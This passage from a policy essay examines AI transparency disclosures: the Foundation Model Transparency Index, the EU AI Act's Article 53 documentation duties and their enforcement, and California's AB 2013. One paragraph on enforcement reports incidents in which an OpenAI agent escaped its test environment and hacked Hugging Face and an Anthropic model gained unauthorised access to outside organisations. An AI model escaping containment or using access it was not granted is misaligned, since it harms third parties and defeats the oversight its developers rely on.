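IBM evidently expects customers to care. It advertises Granite's first place on the Index in IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, and suggests that businesses use its machine-readable disclosures to compare models. This fits Craswell's argument that disclosure can change a seller's behaviour through the response the seller expects. But IBM's advertising doesn't show that any customer chose Granite because of its score. There is also little sign that investors shun low scorers. When the 2025 scores came out, OpenAI, which scored 35, was the world's most valuable private company. A valuation depends on many things, though, and transparency might still have a small effect.

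The evidence that the Index influenced lawmakers is stronger, though it comes mostly from the Index's own team. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition influenced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. Some of this influence may therefore have come from the researchers' expertise rather than the scores.

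### Do intermediaries need a mandate?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not object to experts who read on behalf of others. They argue that reliable intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and do not need a mandate to do their work.

AI offers some support for this. Leading companies began publishing system cards before any law required them, and commentators began to interpret them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes long commentaries on the cards for major new models. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns companies' model documentation into trading cards, so that readers can compare models and find gaps in the safety evidence. The set includes at least eight OpenAI models newer than o3, so it is much more current than the Index. The Index led companies to publish new information in 2024 without any legal power to require it.

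Expert intermediaries also face accumulation, but with AI tools they can cope with far more documents than Chris Consumer could. For the six companies that submitted no report in 2025, the Index's researchers searched for evidence themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, mostly about downstream use and scattered across many pages. On an average of eight, the researchers found information that the agent had missed. They also needed expertise to discard irrelevant material from the agent's results.

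But neither people nor software can find what a company has not published. The agent found almost nothing that the researchers had missed on the upstream indicators. For 59% of those indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. Companies may also stop cooperating. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy.

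The claim about intermediaries is weakest here. A product reviewer can test a toaster, and anyone with access to an AI model can test its answers, but nobody outside the company can observe what data the model was trained on or how much computing it used. The research group Epoch AI estimates computing from outside, and developers reveal the least about the models it thinks used the most. On average, companies earned 26% of the points for computing and 15% for the properties of their training data. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 upstream points. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to withhold information about their data.

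Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that customers do not need this information, because they care about how well a model works, which outsiders can test. This is true of many customers, but the training data also affects what a test result means. If the training data included the test questions, the model's score will overstate its ability, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Independent testers can get round this by writing new questions and keeping them private. They have no comparable way to discover whether a company trained on pirated books, which a business customer worried about legal risk might want to know.

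So intermediaries need a mandate when the evidence stays inside the company, but not when they can test the product themselves. Wan and colleagues, who work on the Index, have reached a similar view from their own experience. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and they suggest that governments consider intervening. They have aligned the Index's data indicators with the EU's template for public summaries of training data, and they expect companies' scores to rise because the law requires these summaries.

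## The EU AI Act: separate documents for regulators, developers and the public

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document much of the information they withhold from the Index, though most of it is not made public. Article 53, which sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model, divides the information among regulators, developers who build on the model, and the public.

### What each reader is owed

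*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, requires a provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, only if the Office requests it. National authorities can also obtain it, but only through the AI Office, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. *Annex XI*, in DATUREX's copy, sets the minimum contents, starting with basics such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence.

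A provider must also inform the firms that build AI systems on its model, which the Act calls downstream providers. According to *Recital 101*, they need this information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The minimum contents, listed in *Annex XII*, are mostly practical: how the model connects to other software, what inputs it accepts and how long they can be, and where the training data came from.

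Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Article 53 also requires the provider to have a copyright policy that respects copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining.

| Document | Reader | Purpose | How the reader gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities | Supervising providers | On request, in confidence |
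| Information for developers (Annex XII) | Firms that build on the model | Using the model well and complying with the Act | From the provider, who must also answer questions |
| Training content summary | The public, including copyright owners | Knowing broadly what the provider trained on | On the provider's website |

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if anyone may use, modify and distribute the model, and if the provider publishes its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. Models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones, are not exempt. Open-source providers must still publish the public summary, which makes sense because a developer can test an open model freely but cannot recover the training data from its parameters. The exemption leaves a gap, because an exempt provider has no duty under Article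 53 to explain its model's limitations to developers, and most model cards on Hugging Face omit them.

### One form with three columns

The law lists the required information but does not prescribe a layout. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies one in its *Model Documentation Form*. Beside each item, the form has columns for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream developers, with crosses to show who receives it. Only developers receive details of the hardware and software the model requires, and only the authorities receive information on energy use and the reasons for design choices. All three receive a description of how the provider cleaned and filtered its data.

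Even for a single item such as model size, the form sets different levels of detail for different readers. The AI Office receives the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10¹⁰, or 73 billion. National authorities and developers receive only a range, which would be 50 to 100 billion for that model. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" among the information developers should have, so they receive less than a literal reading of the law would give them. Most developers will not miss the exact figure, since the form separately lists the hardware they need. But every model above a trillion parameters falls in the same top range, so the ranges cannot be used to compare the sizes of the very largest models.

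The exact number is more useful to the AI Office, because it also receives precise figures for training data and computing. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the form's own examples of 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens imply:

6 × (7.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The form's example for computing is 2.4 × 10²⁵. The examples come from separate fields and do not describe a real model, but if a provider reported all three together, an official would see that the computing figure was nearly four times the estimate and could ask why. There might be a good explanation, such as extensive further training after the first stage. A national authority, which gets a range for size and only the order of magnitude for computing, could make a much rougher check, and a developer could not make one.

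The form also limits overload by recommending a length for most written answers, from 20 words on architecture to 400 on the training process. These total about 1,100 words for developers and 2,700 for the AI Office, plus some short fields. The developers' portion is about as long as a popular Hugging Face card and far shorter than a 120-page system card.

Neither Annex XII nor the form has an item for test results or known weaknesses, which are probably what a developer most needs. Article 53 still requires that developers get a good understanding of the model's limitations, so a provider that only filled in the form might not comply. The Code partly addresses this by letting developers request any other information they need for that understanding, and signatories must normally reply within 14 days. A borrower at a mortgage closing has no comparable right to put a technical question to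 whoever drafted the forms. Still, this right helps only developers who know what to ask, and Boyd's engineers often failed to raise problems that nobody had pointed out to them.

### How far the critique reaches

The file for regulators is a report to government, so the critique of mandated disclosure does not cover it. The file could still be inaccurate or go unread, but those would be failures of supervision.

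The developer's file is closer to the mortgage form, because the law requires it and its reader is a party to the transaction. Only the reader's expertise sets it apart, and that varies widely. A company with its own machine learning team can interpret a context limit or a description of data filtering. But a small firm that adds a chatbot to its booking site may also count as a downstream provider, and it may understand little more than a consumer does.

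Documents also still accumulate. The new file is added to the system card, the terms of service and the programming instructions, and a firm that uses four models will have four sets. If someone adapts a general-purpose model and becomes the provider of the new version, the Code limits their documentation to the changes they made. This is fair to that provider, but the next developer has to read the original provider's file as well. The standard form at least makes the files easier to compare, although signatories may record the information another way.

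The critique applies most closely to the public summary, because an ordinary chatbot user is an inexpert party to a transaction and could do little with it. Copyright owners have a better reason to read it. A novelist or newspaper publisher has no part in the deal between an AI company and its customers, but may want to know whether the company used their work, and a large publisher has lawyers to pursue the matter. For them, the summary serves less to inform a purchase than to alert them to a possible legal claim, so its value depends on whether it is detailed enough to support one.

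### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Officials therefore don't have to rely on the provider's file alone. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

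The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and writes that the Office had been very cooperative before August. In the requests, the Office now assumed that providers had already drafted their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

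The public summaries came under scrutiny early. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these included developers that had not published the training data form or had ignored informal copyright inquiries. A year after the duty began, many companies had supplied only sketchy information about their data, or none. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the summaries, so Euractiv's reporting is the best available evidence of their quality, though it does not show how many were missing or which sections lacked detail.

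Other requests, sent to some developers of the most advanced models, covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor use after release. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office had questioned the two companies about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. One would expect this if voluntary documents leave out what a supervisor needs, though legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

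No fine under these rules appears to have followed by early December 2026. The reports also do not show what the companies answered, so it is too early to say whether the technical file helps the Office make better decisions.

Developers can help with enforcement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a firm report a model provider that it believes has broken the rules, including by failing to supply required information. The firm must identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the claim. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on, especially if the facts of the complaint would reveal who made it.

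### What expertise cannot supply

Some objections to these documents would apply even if every reader were an expert. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes specification, enforcement and outcome gaps in laws that require disclosure about training data. The ten researchers, all at Stanford, are not hostile to disclosure. They include Rishi Bommasani of the Index and Daniel Ho, who studied the restaurant grades.

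The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and the information it requires. In copyright, for example, a novelist wants to know whether a company trained on her book. She may learn from the summary that the company crawled the web and bought private datasets, but however well she understands those categories, she cannot tell from them whether her book was included. She needs "membership access", the ability to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it.

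Testing the model does not solve her problem. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing a recognisable passage, so failing to get one out of it proves little. A word-for-word match does not prove that the model was trained on the passage either, because models sometimes complete passages that were not in their training data. Even with a membership tool, someone would need to check its answers against the data, and "the same text" is hard to define once paraphrases and translations count. If the law permits the training anyway, an accurate answer gives her no remedy. In Europe she would also need to know whether she had validly opted out and whether the company had respected that.

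Enforcement is another problem. US food labels are the usual model for AI disclosure, but when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, even though it had expert scientists and could test products in a laboratory. AI regulators have far fewer specialists, and they cannot check many claims about training data from the model alone.

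An honest public disclosure can also invite a lawsuit. A company that admits using copyrighted books may owe more for infringement than for publishing a vague summary, so it has a reason to be vague. The file given to the AI Office carries less of this risk because the law keeps it confidential. This is a practical argument for separate documents, since a provider may tell a regulator what it would not publish.

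Even an accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the outcome gap. If nearly every leading model is trained on as much of the internet as its developer can collect, a customer who objects to the practice has no real alternative. Companies may also satisfy the law with uninformative disclosures. After American law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because they were less likely to be penalized for overreporting it than for leaving it out. An AI company can protect itself in the same way by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted work.

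Guha and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which Shen and colleagues summarise as saying that disclosure rules for AI may be feasible and cheap to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on. The Code's form shows that some information is easier to collect than to check. The AI Office can count a model's parameters if it obtains access to the model, and can compare the reported computing figure with the size of the model and its data. A provider's statement about how it obtained the data is just as easy to collect, but checking it would require records or the data themselves.

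### California's disclosures to everyone

California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to post information about their training data on their websites, with no separate document for regulators or developers. Legislators argued that Californians needed this information to make informed purchases, the reasoning that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise. Lobbying then weakened the requirements, so that companies had to provide a "high-level summary" instead of the description required by an earlier draft, and could give broad ranges for the number of data points.

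Shen and colleagues found that Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. OpenAI posted a short, general account. Google issued one brief statement for generative AI services ranging from advertising to YouTube, and said that its datasets may include copyrighted material. None of these accounts was specific enough for a copyright owner to learn whether a company had used a particular work.

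The law also sets no standard format for the disclosure and puts no agency in charge of enforcement. California's attorney general can probably act under the state's general unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A private claimant would have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure itself, which is much harder than showing a loss from the copying.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law compelled speech and forced it to reveal trade secrets. It also argued that the law did not make clear how consumers would benefit, so competitors would gain the most. In March 2026 a court disagreed, saying that consumers could use the disclosures, though that could be true even if hardly any do. The European approach largely avoids the dispute over competitors, because the exact figures go to the AI Office and do not appear in the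 public summary that rivals can read.

### The case for the duties

The best argument for Article 53 is that some readers need information that only the provider has, such as the details of training data that most companies withheld from the Index. A developer may also need this information to comply with the law. If its product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories, which include some uses in health care, the developer is responsible for a system whose most important component someone else built. It therefore needs the documentation even if it never compares one model with another.

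A legal duty also makes omissions easier to act on. Developers don't have to explain why a Hugging Face card has no limitations section. Under the Act, a missing training summary can lead to a formal request, as it did in August, and a provider that keeps refusing to answer can be fined for the refusal alone. That threat may lead providers to improve their documents before any official reads them.

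The AI Office also has more help than most consumer protection agencies could expect on such a technical subject. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel's members work part-time and cannot audit every dataset, but they can identify figures that look wrong and questions worth asking.

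Copyright owners are harder to satisfy. The Commission could make the template more detailed, but no plausible summary will list every book in a dataset of trillions of words. Shen and colleagues suggest better technical methods for checking whether a model learned from a given text, and more support for intermediaries who can interpret the disclosures. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the Commission opened a consultation on copyright in September that includes the use of protected works in AI, so the Commission evidently does not consider the present rules final.

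The Act also partly answers the charge that disclosure displaces stronger protections. Besides keeping the documents, providers of models with systemic risk must test the models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. For other general-purpose models, Article 53 requires little beyond the documents and a copyright policy. If the AI Office never asks for those documents, bad ones may be discovered only when a developer complains.
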